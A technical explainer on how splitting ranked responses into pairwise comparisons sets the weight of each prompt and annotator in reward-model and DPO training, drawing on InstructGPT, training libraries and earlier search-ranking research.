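# How turning rankings into pairwise comparisons changes the weight of prompts and annotators in preference training

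## From ranked responses to a trained model

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. The model first learns to continue text from the web, then learns the question-and-answer format from worked examples. In preference training, a judge, either a person or another AI model, compares several responses to the same request, and developers adjust the language model to produce more of what the judge preferred. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the effect as largely one of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Preference training is now often accompanied by a newer stage, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

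Judges often rank several responses at once, but the most common training loss (the quantity that training is meant to minimize) compares only two responses at a time. So a developer has to split each ranking into pairs, and that step affects how much each prompt and each judge counts in the finished model.

### One prompt and four responses

Suppose the prompt, the text that a user sends to the model, is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." A developer has a model write four responses. Response A explains plainly that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B gives the same account but uses the word "wavelength" without explaining it. Response C is one line stating that the air makes the sky blue, which is true but unhelpful. Response D wrongly describes the blue as a reflection of the sea. An annotator, the person or AI model judging the responses, ranks them A, B, C,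 D from best to worst.

The prompt, the four responses and their ranking together make one item of preference data. The ranking is purely relative. Lambert notes that the preferred response is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives, and that a model can still learn from a set of wrong responses if they are ranked well. Relative judgments are also easier to collect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute number. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers.

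Preference data can take other forms than the sky example. According to Lambert, the usual interface has the annotator place a preference on a scale, for instance from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and developers commonly keep only the winner and loser, discarding the strength of the preference. Human judgments are expensive, and Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. AI judges cost far less, and in academic work their preferences perform about as well. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but nobody outside them knows what mix of human and AI preferences they use.

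### The reward model

A ranking covers only the responses that annotators compared. To score other responses, developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. It is usually a language model with its last layer, which predicts the next word, replaced by a small layer with one output. After training, it should give higher scores to the responses that annotators would prefer, even for prompts that no annotator saw.

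The standard recipe trains on comparisons. A comparison is a record that one response to a prompt beat another, and the ranking A, B, C, D implies six of them: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D. To turn a comparison into something a network can learn from, developers need a rule that links scores to choices. They nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, which is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths", and to its later formal statement by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. With r(A) for the score of response A, and e raised to that score as its strength, the formula is

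P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the score difference, so adding ten points to every score changes no probability.

Suppose that partway through training the reward model gives A a score of 2, B a score of 1, C a score of 0 and D a score of −1. The difference between A and B is 1, and the formula gives A a 73.1% chance of winning. The annotator did prefer A. The loss for this comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

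loss = −ln P(A beats B) = −ln 0.731 = 0.313

If the two scores had been equal, the probability would have been one half and the loss 0.693. If B had been a point ahead, the loss would have been 1.313. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, which here means raising A's score relative to B's. The strength of the push on the score difference equals the probability that the model assigned to the wrong outcome, which is 0.269 when A is a point ahead and 0.731 when B is. A comparison therefore changes the model very little if the model already assigns a high probability to the correct outcome.

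The same calculation for all six comparisons gives:

| Comparison | Score difference | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| B over D | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

These six training examples come from one annotator in one sitting. They are partly redundant as a record of the annotator's judgment, since A over B, B over C and C over D already determine the whole order.

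### From scores to a language model

Once the reward model works, developers turn to the language model itself. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process would drive the language model toward whatever odd text happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

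reward = r(response) − β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

The number β sets how dearly the language model pays for drifting away from its starting point.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known account of the full procedure, describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Annotators ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those rankings. The reinforcement learning stage then used about 31,000 prompts with no human judgments. At that stage the rankings affected the language model only through the reward model's scores, so any prompt or annotator with an outsized influence on the reward model also had an outsized influence on the reward that the language model was trained to maximize.

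### A formula for the whole ranking

Breaking the ranking into pairs is one option. The Plackett-Luce model instead gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. It treats the annotator as choosing the best response from all four, then the best of the three that remain, and so on down. At each step a response's chance is its strength divided by the total strength of everything still available. For k responses, numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is a product of such fractions:

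P(1, 2, …, k) = the product, over positions j from 1 to k, of e^r(j) / (e^r(j) + e^r(j+1) + … + e^r(k))

In the sky example the strengths of A, B, C and D are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. The successive choices come out as follows:

- A from all four: 7.39 / 11.48 = 0.644
- B from B, C and D: 2.72 / 4.09 = 0.665
- C from C and D: 1 / 1.37 = 0.731
- D from D alone: 1

Their product gives the observed ranking a probability of 0.313. That is high, since each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of 0.042 if the scores were equal. The loss is again the negative logarithm, here 1.16, and the ranking enters training as a single example.

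With two responses there is only one choice to make, so Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry, as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) notes. In longer rankings, if annotators follow Plackett-Luce, the probability that A ranks anywhere above B is still exactly the Bradley-Terry figure, 73.1%. How well each loss recovers the true scores from a limited number of rankings is a separate statistical question.

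Plackett-Luce assumes what Fang and colleagues call Luce's choice axiom, which says that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. This assumption is convenient but often wrong. Suppose the developer adds a fifth response that is A with one comma moved. Annotators picking the best response would probably split A's share of the picks between A and the near-duplicate, and would pick B about as often as before. Under the axiom, however, adding the near-duplicate lowers the chances of picking A and B by the same proportion. Such near-duplicates are a real possibility when one model writes all the responses.

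### Why developers collect rankings

The reason is mostly that ranking requires less reading. Judging the four sky responses pair by pair would take six tasks, and annotators would read the prompt six times and responses twelve times. Ranking them takes one task, with one reading of the prompt and one of each response. With nine responses, pairwise judging would take 36 tasks and 72 response readings, while ranking would take one task and nine response readings. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) also notes that the work of comparing items in general grows with the square of the number of items if annotators have to judge every pair.

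In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues showed people four options at a time because more options help to "amortize the cost of reading and understanding the prompt". They asked only for the best of the four, and their loss was only the first step of the Plackett-Luce calculation. Ouyang and colleagues went further and had annotators rank between four and nine responses, "in order to speed up comparison collection". Before ranking, their annotators rated the quality of each response from 1 to 7 and completed a checklist covering such things as violent content and harmful advice. That work grows with the number of responses, but once it is done, ranking them produces the additional comparisons with little extra effort.

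Annotators can settle most pairs without giving a full ranking. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021), a study of how people judge closeness of meaning, asked annotators to name only the best and worst of four items. Those two answers settle five of the six pairs. If the sky annotator had named A as best and D as worst, only the order of B and C would have been unknown.

Ranking is harder when several responses are about equally good, because a full order forces annotators to make distinctions they may not see. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties in such cases and dropped the tied pairs from training, so a ranking of nine could yield fewer than 36 comparisons. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) give this difficulty as one reason human judgments so often stay pairwise, and argue that this changes with AI annotators. In their robotics experiments,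 a model that reads both images and text ranked three, four or five camera images of a robot arm by progress on its task in a single query, which implies three, six or ten comparisons. An AI annotator does not tire over thousands of such queries, although it may also confuse images that look alike. If AI judges continue to take over this work, longer rankings could well become more common.

### Training without a reward model

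Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, using the method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), known as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the algebra behind it. For any given scores r, the best solution to the reinforcement learning problem with its drift penalty is to multiply the original model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this equation gives a response's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its original probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a Bradley-Terry comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores, and the logistic loss applies as before. If β is 0.1 and training has so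 far doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response B, the implied score difference is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.139, which gives A a 53.5% chance of winning and a loss of 0.626. Further steps raise A's probability relative to B's. The comparisons can also come from rankings, and one experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* turned four responses per prompt into six pairs.

With or without a reward model, the usual training data are comparisons, and one network is trained to fit all of them. The sky prompt contributes six comparisons, a prompt with two responses contributes one, and a prompt with nine can contribute 36. How much does each prompt count when prompts differ in their number of responses?

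## How the number of responses sets the weight of a prompt

By default, a prompt's weight is proportional to its number of comparisons, so a prompt with nine ranked responses has 36 times the weight of a prompt with two. Developers can correct this imbalance when they add up the losses of the individual comparisons.

### Three ways to add up the comparisons

Let n stand for the number of comparisons that a prompt contributes, which is k(k−1)/2 for a full ranking of k responses. In shorthand, the Bradley-Terry loss of one comparison is −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ is the logistic function. A developer can combine these losses in several ways, of which three matter most here:

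- Pair-summed loss = the sum, over all prompts, of the losses of all n comparisons
- Prompt-averaged loss = the sum, over all prompts, of (1/n) × the losses of all n comparisons
- Capped loss = the sum, over all prompts, of the losses of at most c comparisons, drawn at random from the n

A plain average over all comparisons gives prompts the same relative weights as the pair-summed loss, because dividing the sum by the number of comparisons scales every prompt's contribution equally.

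Training follows the gradient, which records how much the loss would change with a small change in each of the network's parameters. For one comparison,

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × (gradient of r(winner) − gradient of r(loser))

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the observed outcome, and 1 − p is the push on the score difference described earlier. If g is the average of these gradients over a prompt's n comparisons, the prompt contributes n × g to the gradient of the pair-summed loss and g to that of the prompt-averaged loss. With a cap it contributes c × g on average if n is larger than c, and n × g otherwise. The multiplier in front of g is the prompt's weight.

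| Responses (k) | Comparisons (n) | Weight, pair-summed | Weight, cap of ten | Weight, prompt-averaged | Comparisons that include a given response (k−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 36 | 36 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

In the sky example, the six comparisons together push A's score up by 0.436 and B's up by 0.119, and push C's down by 0.119 and D's down by 0.436. Averaging within the prompt divides all four pushes by six. Their proportions stay the same, but the sky prompt has less influence on the shared network relative to other prompts.

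The weight is only a multiplier, and a prompt's total push on the model also depends on how well the model already predicts the comparisons. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, every comparison pushes with strength one half, so a prompt with nine responses pushes six times as hard in total as a prompt with four. The ratio changes as the scores spread out. If the nine responses lie one point apart, as the four sky responses do, the model already predicts most of the pairs well, and the total push is only about 3.1 times that of the sky prompt. If the nine responses span the same three points as the sky responses, the ratio is about 8.1.

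Averaging by prompt also gives each response less weight when its prompt has more responses. When all scores are equal, the better of two responses receives a push of one half, while the best of nine receives one ninth. Dividing by k − 1 instead of n would make every response count equally and give a prompt a weight of k/2.

### A dataset with mostly short rankings

If 900 prompts have four ranked responses each and 100 have nine, the first group yields 900 × 6 = 5,400 comparisons and the second yields 100 × 36 = 3,600.

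| Rule | Total weight of the four-response prompts | Total weight of the nine-response prompts | Share of the nine-response prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-summed | 5,400 | 3,600 | 40% |
| Equal weight per response | 1,800 | 450 | 20% |
| Cap of ten pairs per prompt | 5,400 | 1,000 | 15.6% |
| Prompt-averaged | 900 | 100 | 10% |

In a dataset of 100 prompts with nine responses each and 900 with four, the pair-summed loss gives the nine-response prompts 40% of the weight, although they are 10% of the prompts. Averaging by prompt would give the same weights if the dataset contained six copies of each nine-response prompt. If the other 900 prompts had two responses each instead of four, the nine-response prompts would have 80% of the weight.

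A cap of six comparisons per prompt would give all 1,000 prompts equal weight, but it would discard 30 of the 36 comparisons from each long ranking. Choosing the pairs to keep at random preserves the average gradient, whereas keeping only the best response against the worst selects the pairs that are easiest for a reward model to order, and these soon contribute little to the gradient. Search engineers faced the same choice much earlier, because queries return very different numbers of documents.

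### How InstructGPT's reward model overfitted

OpenAI ran into the problem with InstructGPT, for which it collected rankings of four to nine responses. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from their annotators, about 40 contractors. Each ranking would give 6 to 36 comparisons, for a total of about 199,000 to 1.2 million before ties are removed.

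At first the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, as if they were unrelated. A single pass over this dataset made the reward model overfit: it kept improving on the training comparisons while getting worse at predicting new ones. The team then grouped all comparisons from one prompt into a single element of a batch, the set of examples that a network processes between two updates of its parameters. The reward model no longer overfitted in one pass, and its accuracy and loss on held-out data were "much improved", though the team published no figures for the improvement.

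In the final run, a 6-billion-parameter reward model made one pass over the data in batches of 64 prompts. Each batch held up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons, and the whole run took only about 520 updates. Grouping each prompt's comparisons together also saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once to get its score and could then compare responses by subtracting their scores.

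Ouyang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to repetition. When the comparisons are shuffled, each response to a nine-response prompt appears in eight of them and can contribute to eight separate updates, so one pass over the data resembles eight passes for that response. The team already knew that training its reward models for several passes quickly worsened their predictions on held-out data, whereas changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference to the final model. Grouping therefore removed the repetition within a pass, but a second pass would still have made the model overfit.

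The comparisons from one ranking also share one annotator's judgment, including any mistakes. Suppose an annotator ranks a response first that most people would have ranked fifth, perhaps because it mentions the annotator's home town. This mistake reverses four comparisons, all in favor of the same response. If the network trains on them at four different times, the effect is much like repeated confirmation, although four separately recruited annotators would be unlikely to make the same mistake. The number of possible orders gives a rough measure of the redundancy. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, whereas 36 unrelated comparisons could carry 36 bits. For four responses, the figures are 4.6 and 6 bits.

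*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar problem with reward models trained on scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses. The researchers turned each scientist's ratings of five hypotheses into pairs. When they included pairs that followed from other pairs, training accuracy came near 90% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, not far above the 50% expected from chance. They solved the problem by leaving those pairs out, whereas OpenAI had kept every pair and grouped them. Leaving pairs out also changes the weights of prompts. If a developer compares only neighboring responses in each ranking, a prompt with k responses yields k − 1 comparisons, and the nine-response prompts in the example above would make up 23% of the total.

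*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test of DPO, which uses no reward model, on a sonnet-writing task. Training on one pair for each of 65 prompts raised the score, a measure of character overlap with a reference text, by 0.28 points, from 41.46 to 41.74. With 325 pairs, five for each prompt with slightly different losing continuations, training became unstable and never improved on the starting model. A 0.28-point difference on such a small dataset is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other two cases.

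### Overfitting from rare comparisons

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a different explanation, based on the loss function and uneven numbers of comparisons. In its example, three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the score difference between options 1 and 2. Option 1 wins the single comparison with option 3 with probability 0.73. Whichever option wins, the loss −ln σ(d) keeps falling as d, the winner's score minus the loser's, grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. Continued training therefore drives the difference between options 1 and 3 toward plus or minus infinity, as if the winner were certain to win every time.

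In 27% of cases, a worthless option ends up with the highest score, and a language model trained against these scores would learn to produce it. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed dataset size above 500, there is a three-option problem in which the fitted scores have at least a 0.09 probability of predicting new comparisons worse than the true scores by an arbitrarily large margin. With a fixed pattern of comparisons and unlimited data, the fitted scores converge to the true ones, so this problem only affects pairs with few comparisons.

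In language model training, nearly every pair resembles the lone contest between options 1 and 3, because one annotator usually ranks a given set of responses once. A full ranking does not limit the gaps between scores either. If the scores are in the right order, doubling all the gaps makes them fit the sky ranking better, and the loss approaches zero only as the gaps become infinite. In practice, developers limit this growth mainly by stopping training early, and the network is also constrained by having to fit many prompts with the same parameters.

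This account fits well with OpenAI's observations, since every extra update on the same responses pushes their scores further toward the extremes. But it leads to a different remedy, in which Zhu and colleagues update the data along with the model. After each pass, they replace the hard win-or-loss labels with softer probabilities that take the model's own predictions into account. Scores for frequently compared pairs still approach the truth, while rare comparisons lose most of their influence. In experiments on small option-choosing problems and on neural networks, this method trained rewards better than the standard loss. However, softer labels don't change the number of comparisons per prompt, so a developer who used them with a pair-summed loss would still give a nine-response prompt 36 terms and a two-response prompt one.

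### Reading the InstructGPT loss closely

Whether OpenAI's remedy also gave prompts equal weight depends on a detail of notation. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues printed is, in the notation used here,

loss = −(1/n) × E[ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))], with n = K(K−1)/2

The symbol E stands for an average over comparisons drawn from D, the dataset of human comparisons. Taken literally, the formula does not equalize prompts. Suppose D holds one prompt with four responses, which gives 6 comparisons, and one with nine, which gives 36. A random draw comes from the nine-response prompt 36 times out of 42, or 86% of the time. The factor 1/n multiplies the average as a whole, so it does not change that share. It is also unclear which n to use, since n is 6 for one prompt and 36 for the other. If n were a single constant, it would have almost no effect on training, because OpenAI used the Adam optimizer,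 which adjusts its step size to the typical size of recent gradients and so cancels out constant factors.

The formula gives prompts equal weight if the factor moves inside the average and uses each prompt's own n. Each of the 36 comparisons from one prompt then counts 1/36 and each of the six from the other counts 1/6, so each prompt gets half the weight. Lambert reads the loss this way, writing that the comparisons from one prompt are "averaged together", which keeps prompts with many responses from dominating. Lambert prints the factor in the same place as OpenAI did, so this reading depends on the surrounding description. It is probably correct, because OpenAI made each prompt a single batch element and counted its batch size in prompts, and a factor of 1/n would serve no purpose if it were the same for every prompt.

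Ties can lower a prompt's weight. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses and declares two pairs tied, leaving four of the six comparisons. If the software divides the sum of their losses by six, as the printed factor implies, the prompt has a weight of two thirds. If it divides by four, the weight is one. Ouyang and colleagues did not specify which divisor they used.

OpenAI also did not report how the number of responses varied by topic, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the choice of loss affected each topic's weight. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset. Under a pair-summed loss, their share of the weight would have been 83% if all of them had nine responses and all other prompts had four, and 12% in the opposite case. The actual share was almost certainly between these extremes. If the number of responses was unrelated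 to the topic, the share would have stayed near 45.6% under either loss.

### Grouping without averaging, and the reverse

OpenAI's remedy combined two changes. Grouping puts all comparisons from a prompt into the same update, and averaging gives every prompt the same weight. Lambert's book presents them together, but a developer can make either change without the other.

| | Every comparison counts 1 | Every comparison counts 1/n |
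|---|---|---|
| Comparisons shuffled | Weight n; up to k − 1 updates per response in each pass | Weight 1; up to k − 1 updates per response in each pass |
| Comparisons grouped by prompt | Weight n; one update per response in each pass | Weight 1; one update per response in each pass |

OpenAI moved from the upper left cell to, most likely, the lower right one. It published no results for the other two cells, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from grouping and how much from averaging. OpenAI's explanation, that the earlier method made repeated updates on the same responses, concerns only grouping. Averaging may also have helped, since it reduces the influence of the longest rankings, whose comparisons are the most redundant. But it would be a mistake to cite the InstructGPT result as evidence that equal prompt weights improve a reward model.

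Keeping a prompt's responses together is harder when they don't all fit into memory. *Cheems* (2025), which presents Chinese reward models and preference data with several responses per prompt, puts all of a prompt's responses into one batch where they fit and moves the excess to later batches. Each response appears only once, to limit overfitting, a choice for which the paper cites the InstructGPT work. Comparisons between responses in different batches are therefore lost. If six of nine responses went into one batch and three into the next, 15 + 3 = 18 of the 36 comparisons would remain. *Cheems* also adds a term to the loss that discourages extreme scores, which works against the runaway score gaps in the three-option example.

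Limiting each prompt to one comparison gives all prompts equal weight and uses each prompt in only one update, but it discards most of the annotators' work.

### What current training libraries do

Most developers outside the large laboratories use open-source libraries, and the common ones leave both decisions to whoever prepares the data. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the guide to the reward trainer in the company's widely used TRL library, requires records with one chosen and one rejected response. The trainer averages the loss over these records, and the guide lists no setting for weighting a prompt or keeping its records together. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the same two-response format for DPO.

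A developer who splits rankings into all their pairs and feeds them to this trainer therefore gets the pair-summed loss on shuffled comparisons, the arrangement that failed at OpenAI. By default, the trainer also makes the repetition worse by passing over the data three times, so each response in a ranking of nine would take part in 24 comparisons. It also discards by default any record in which either response exceeds 1,024 tokens (word fragments). One overlong response among nine thus removes eight comparisons and lowers the prompt's weight from 36 to 28, which few developers probably intend.

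The data format in NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* lists the responses to a prompt with a rank for each, but the reward trainer accepts only two responses per record. The DPO trainer in NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* has the same limit, so users have to split a ranking of nine responses into separate records before training. OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* also describes a format with one chosen and one rejected response. Its options for reward models include a margin for each record, by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's, but no weight for each prompt. The example command makes a single pass through the data, which avoids repeating records. The source code of EasyDeL, a smaller library, also computes its loss on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

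With these tools, the script that turns rankings into records sets the weight of each prompt. The choice of which pairs to include can change the size of a dataset severalfold. RLHFlow (2024), an open-source project, lists 267,416 pairs for the public UltraFeedback data when all pairs are used, and 62,793 for a cleaned version that pairs the best response with one random other.

Developers who want equal prompt weights can attach 1/n to each record and change a line or two of the loss function to multiply by it. The model would still update repeatedly on the same responses, so they would also need to write batching code that groups each prompt's records. It is simpler to draw one random comparison per prompt in each pass, and a new one in the next. The gradient then equals, on average, that of the prompt-averaged loss, and no response appears twice within a pass. However, over three passes,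 a prompt with nine responses would use at most three of its 36 comparisons.

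## What search ranking research found about queries with many documents

Search engine developers met the same imbalance in the 2000s, when they began to train ranking functions on human judgments. They had queries in place of prompts and documents in place of responses. A patent, Microsoft's *Learning a document ranking using a loss function with a rank pair*, gives an example with two queries, one with 40 documents and one with 5. A complete ordering of the 40 documents yields 780 pairs, and an ordering of the 5 yields 10. A ranking function that orders 780 of the 790 pairs correctly could do so in very different ways:

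| | 40-document query | 5-document query | Accuracy over all pairs | Accuracy averaged over queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 770 of 780 correct | 10 of 10 correct | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Function 2 | 780 of 780 correct | 0 of 10 correct | 98.7% | 50% |

Both functions make ten errors, so a training method that counts wrong pairs rates them equally, even though function 2 completely reverses the results of the shorter query. The longer query has 8 times as many documents as the shorter one but 78 times as many pairs.

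Queries with the same number of documents can produce very different numbers of pairs. Search judges usually grade each document, for instance as relevant or irrelevant, and two documents with the same grade form no pair. If judges find one relevant document among 100, the query yields 99 pairs, but if they find 50, it yields 2,500. In a survey, Liu (2009) describes data from a commercial search engine in which the number of pairs per query was heavily skewed for this reason.

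### A weight for each query

In 2006, Cao, Xu and colleagues, in *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval*, proposed a correction to Ranking SVM, a standard method at the time. Ranking SVM is a linear model. It multiplies each feature of a document, such as how often the query's words occur in it, by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Its loss for a pair is

loss = max(0, 1 − (score of the better document − score of the worse document))

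which is zero once the better document leads by at least one point. Training minimizes the sum of these losses over all pairs, plus λ times the sum of the squared feature weights, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

To demonstrate the imbalance, the team picked queries 12 and 50 at random from OHSUMED, a medical collection. They trained one model on each query and a third on both. In a two-dimensional plot of the data, the third model lay close to the model for query 50, which had more relevant documents and therefore more pairs. The team judged this by eye and gave no measure of closeness, but they observed the same tendency in the rest of the collection.

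Their remedy multiplies the loss of every pair by a parameter that depends on the query:

μ = largest number of pairs for any query / number of pairs for this query

In Microsoft's example, μ is 1 for the query with more documents and 78 for the one with fewer, so function 1's ten errors count as 10 and function 2's ten errors count as 780. Every query gets the same total weight, as every prompt does in the prompt-averaged loss. Because μ equalizes the weights by raising those of queries with few documents, the total loss is larger than before, and the λ penalty counts for relatively less unless the developer raises λ too.

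Cao and colleagues also increased the penalty for errors that involve highly relevant documents, because search users mostly look at the first few results. They measured success partly by NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a ranking places the most relevant documents near the top. To set the penalties, they took perfect rankings, swapped two documents with different grades, and recorded the average fall in NDCG@1, which is calculated from only the first result.

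The experiments compared conventional Ranking SVM with three modified versions, which added μ, the top-rank penalties, or both. The first dataset, OHSUMED, has 106 queries and 16,140 graded documents. Some of its queries have fewer than 1,000 pairs, while others have more than 10,000. On OHSUMED, μ alone improved on the conventional method, and both changes together did better than either alone. The second dataset, from a commercial web search engine, had 2,198 queries, 74,276 graded documents and 426 features per document. Both changes together again did best, but μ alone made little difference, and the top-rank penalties brought a larger gain.

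The design separates the two changes, but the published results give little evidence about μ. The team showed the accuracies only in bar charts, and their significance test compared only the combined method with the conventional one (p = 0.039 on OHSUMED). That test used NDCG@1, the measure from which they had derived the top-rank penalties, so it favored the second change. Liu credits query normalization with a significant improvement, but the 2006 experiments alone are not enough to support that claim.

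Cao and colleagues attribute the weak result on web data to mild imbalance, since most of those queries had fewer than 100 pairs. This explanation is incomplete because μ depends on the ratios between queries' pair counts. A query with 90 pairs outweighs one with 3 by 30 to 1, although both have fewer than 100.

### Removing one query from the training data

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Query-Level Stability and Generalization in Learning to Rank*, gave a theory for the correction and tested it more cleanly. People evaluate search engines by scoring each query and averaging the scores, so the researchers define the loss of a query as the average loss of its pairs, and the quantity to minimize as the expected loss of a randomly drawn query. Ranking SVM instead minimizes the average loss of a randomly drawn pair. The two goals are the same only if every query has the same number of pairs.

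Their main tool is stability, the largest change in the loss of any pair that can result from removing one query from the training data. An unstable method depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the dataset, so its performance in training is a poor guide to its performance on new queries. For r training queries, they prove these limits:

- Ranking SVM: change ≤ (4κ² / λr) × (largest number of pairs per query / mean number of pairs per query)
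- Normalized version: change ≤ 4κ² / λr

Here κ is a limit on the size of the documents' feature vectors, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The bounds differ only by a factor equal to the ratio of the largest to the mean number of pairs per query. In the earlier dataset of 900 prompts with four responses and 100 with nine, the largest number is 36 and the mean is 9, so the bound for the pair-summed loss would be four times as high.

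In the worst case, a single query supplies almost all the pairs. The ratio then approaches r and cancels the r in the denominator, so adding queries no longer makes the method more stable. Lan and colleagues use these limits to bound how far the expected loss on new queries can exceed the training loss. For the normalized version, the terms that the bound adds to the training loss shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√r. For Ranking SVM in the worst case, they grow with the number of queries, so the bound gives no useful guarantee, though this doesn't show that Ranking SVM gets worse with more data. If the numbers of pairs per query have a fixed mean and variance, both methods converge at the same rate as the dataset grows, and the imbalance affects only the constant.

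For the experiment, the team sampled 1,200 queries from a search engine, each with hundreds of graded documents, and used 200 for training, 500 for choosing λ and 500 for testing. They trained both methods, deleted one random training query, trained again, and recorded the largest change in loss on any test pair. They did this 30 times with different deletions:

| | Ranking SVM | Normalized version |
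|---|---|---|
| Mean of the largest changes | 1.23 | 0.12 |
| Highest of the 30 | 4.53 | 0.27 |
| Mean average precision on test queries | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Mean average precision (MAP) measures how high the relevant documents rank for each query and averages this over queries. Normalization made the model about ten times as stable by this worst-case measure, but accuracy rose by only two points, on a single split of the data. This comparison leaves out the second change of 2006, so it is better evidence for normalization itself. Some of the difference in stability may still come from λ, which the team chose separately for each method.

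### ListNet and later neural rankers

A more radical response was to give up pairs altogether. In 2007, Cao, Qin and colleagues, in *Learning to Rank*, introduced ListNet, which treats the whole list of documents for a query as one training example. (Zhe Cao led this work, and Yunbo Cao the 2006 paper.) They had four complaints about pairwise training:

- It minimizes errors in classifying pairs, which is a different goal from ranking documents well.
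- The large number of pairs makes it slow.
- It treats pairs as independent, although pairs from one query share documents.
- The number of pairs varies so much between queries that the model favors queries with many.

To support the last complaint, they counted the pairs for each query in OHSUMED. Of the 106 queries, 61 had fewer than 5,000 pairs, 29 had between 5,000 and 10,000, and 16 had more, including two with at least 20,000. Those 16 queries, 15% of the total, must have held at least 26% of the pairs, and probably closer to 40%.

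ListNet converts the model's scores for a query into each document's probability of ranking first, which is the first step of the Plackett-Luce calculation. It converts the judges' grades in the same way, and the loss measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

loss of a query = −(sum over documents of P_judges × ln P_model)

The push on each document's score equals the difference between its two probabilities. The absolute values of these differences add up to at most 2, whether a query has 5 documents or 1,000, so no query can dominate just because it has more documents.

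RankNet is the most informative comparison because it trained the same kind of neural network as ListNet, using the logistic pair loss that reward models now use. With two documents per query, the two losses are equivalent. On a collection of government web pages with 50 queries, ListNet reached a MAP of 0.216 and RankNet 0.197. On OHSUMED, where the skew in pair counts was well documented, ListNet reached 0.305 and RankNet 0.303. If unequal pair counts were the main weakness of pairwise training, OHSUMED should have shown a clearer gain. Cao, Qin and colleagues call the imbalance only one apparent reason for ListNet's advantage. They suggest that the pairwise loss is also a poor proxy for ranking quality. In one RankNet run, NDCG began to fall after about 60 passes while the pairwise loss was still improving.

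Benchmark results in Liu's survey also suggest causes other than the weighting. In four of its seven datasets, the task is to find a particular home page or named page, so each query generally has one correct answer among about 1,000 documents. Nearly every query therefore yields about the same number of pairs, and normalization changes almost nothing. ListNet still had a higher MAP than Ranking SVM on three of these four datasets, by 0.013 to 0.025, and a slightly lower one on the fourth. On OHSUMED, its lead was 0.013. Some pairwise methods also beat ListNet on individual datasets.

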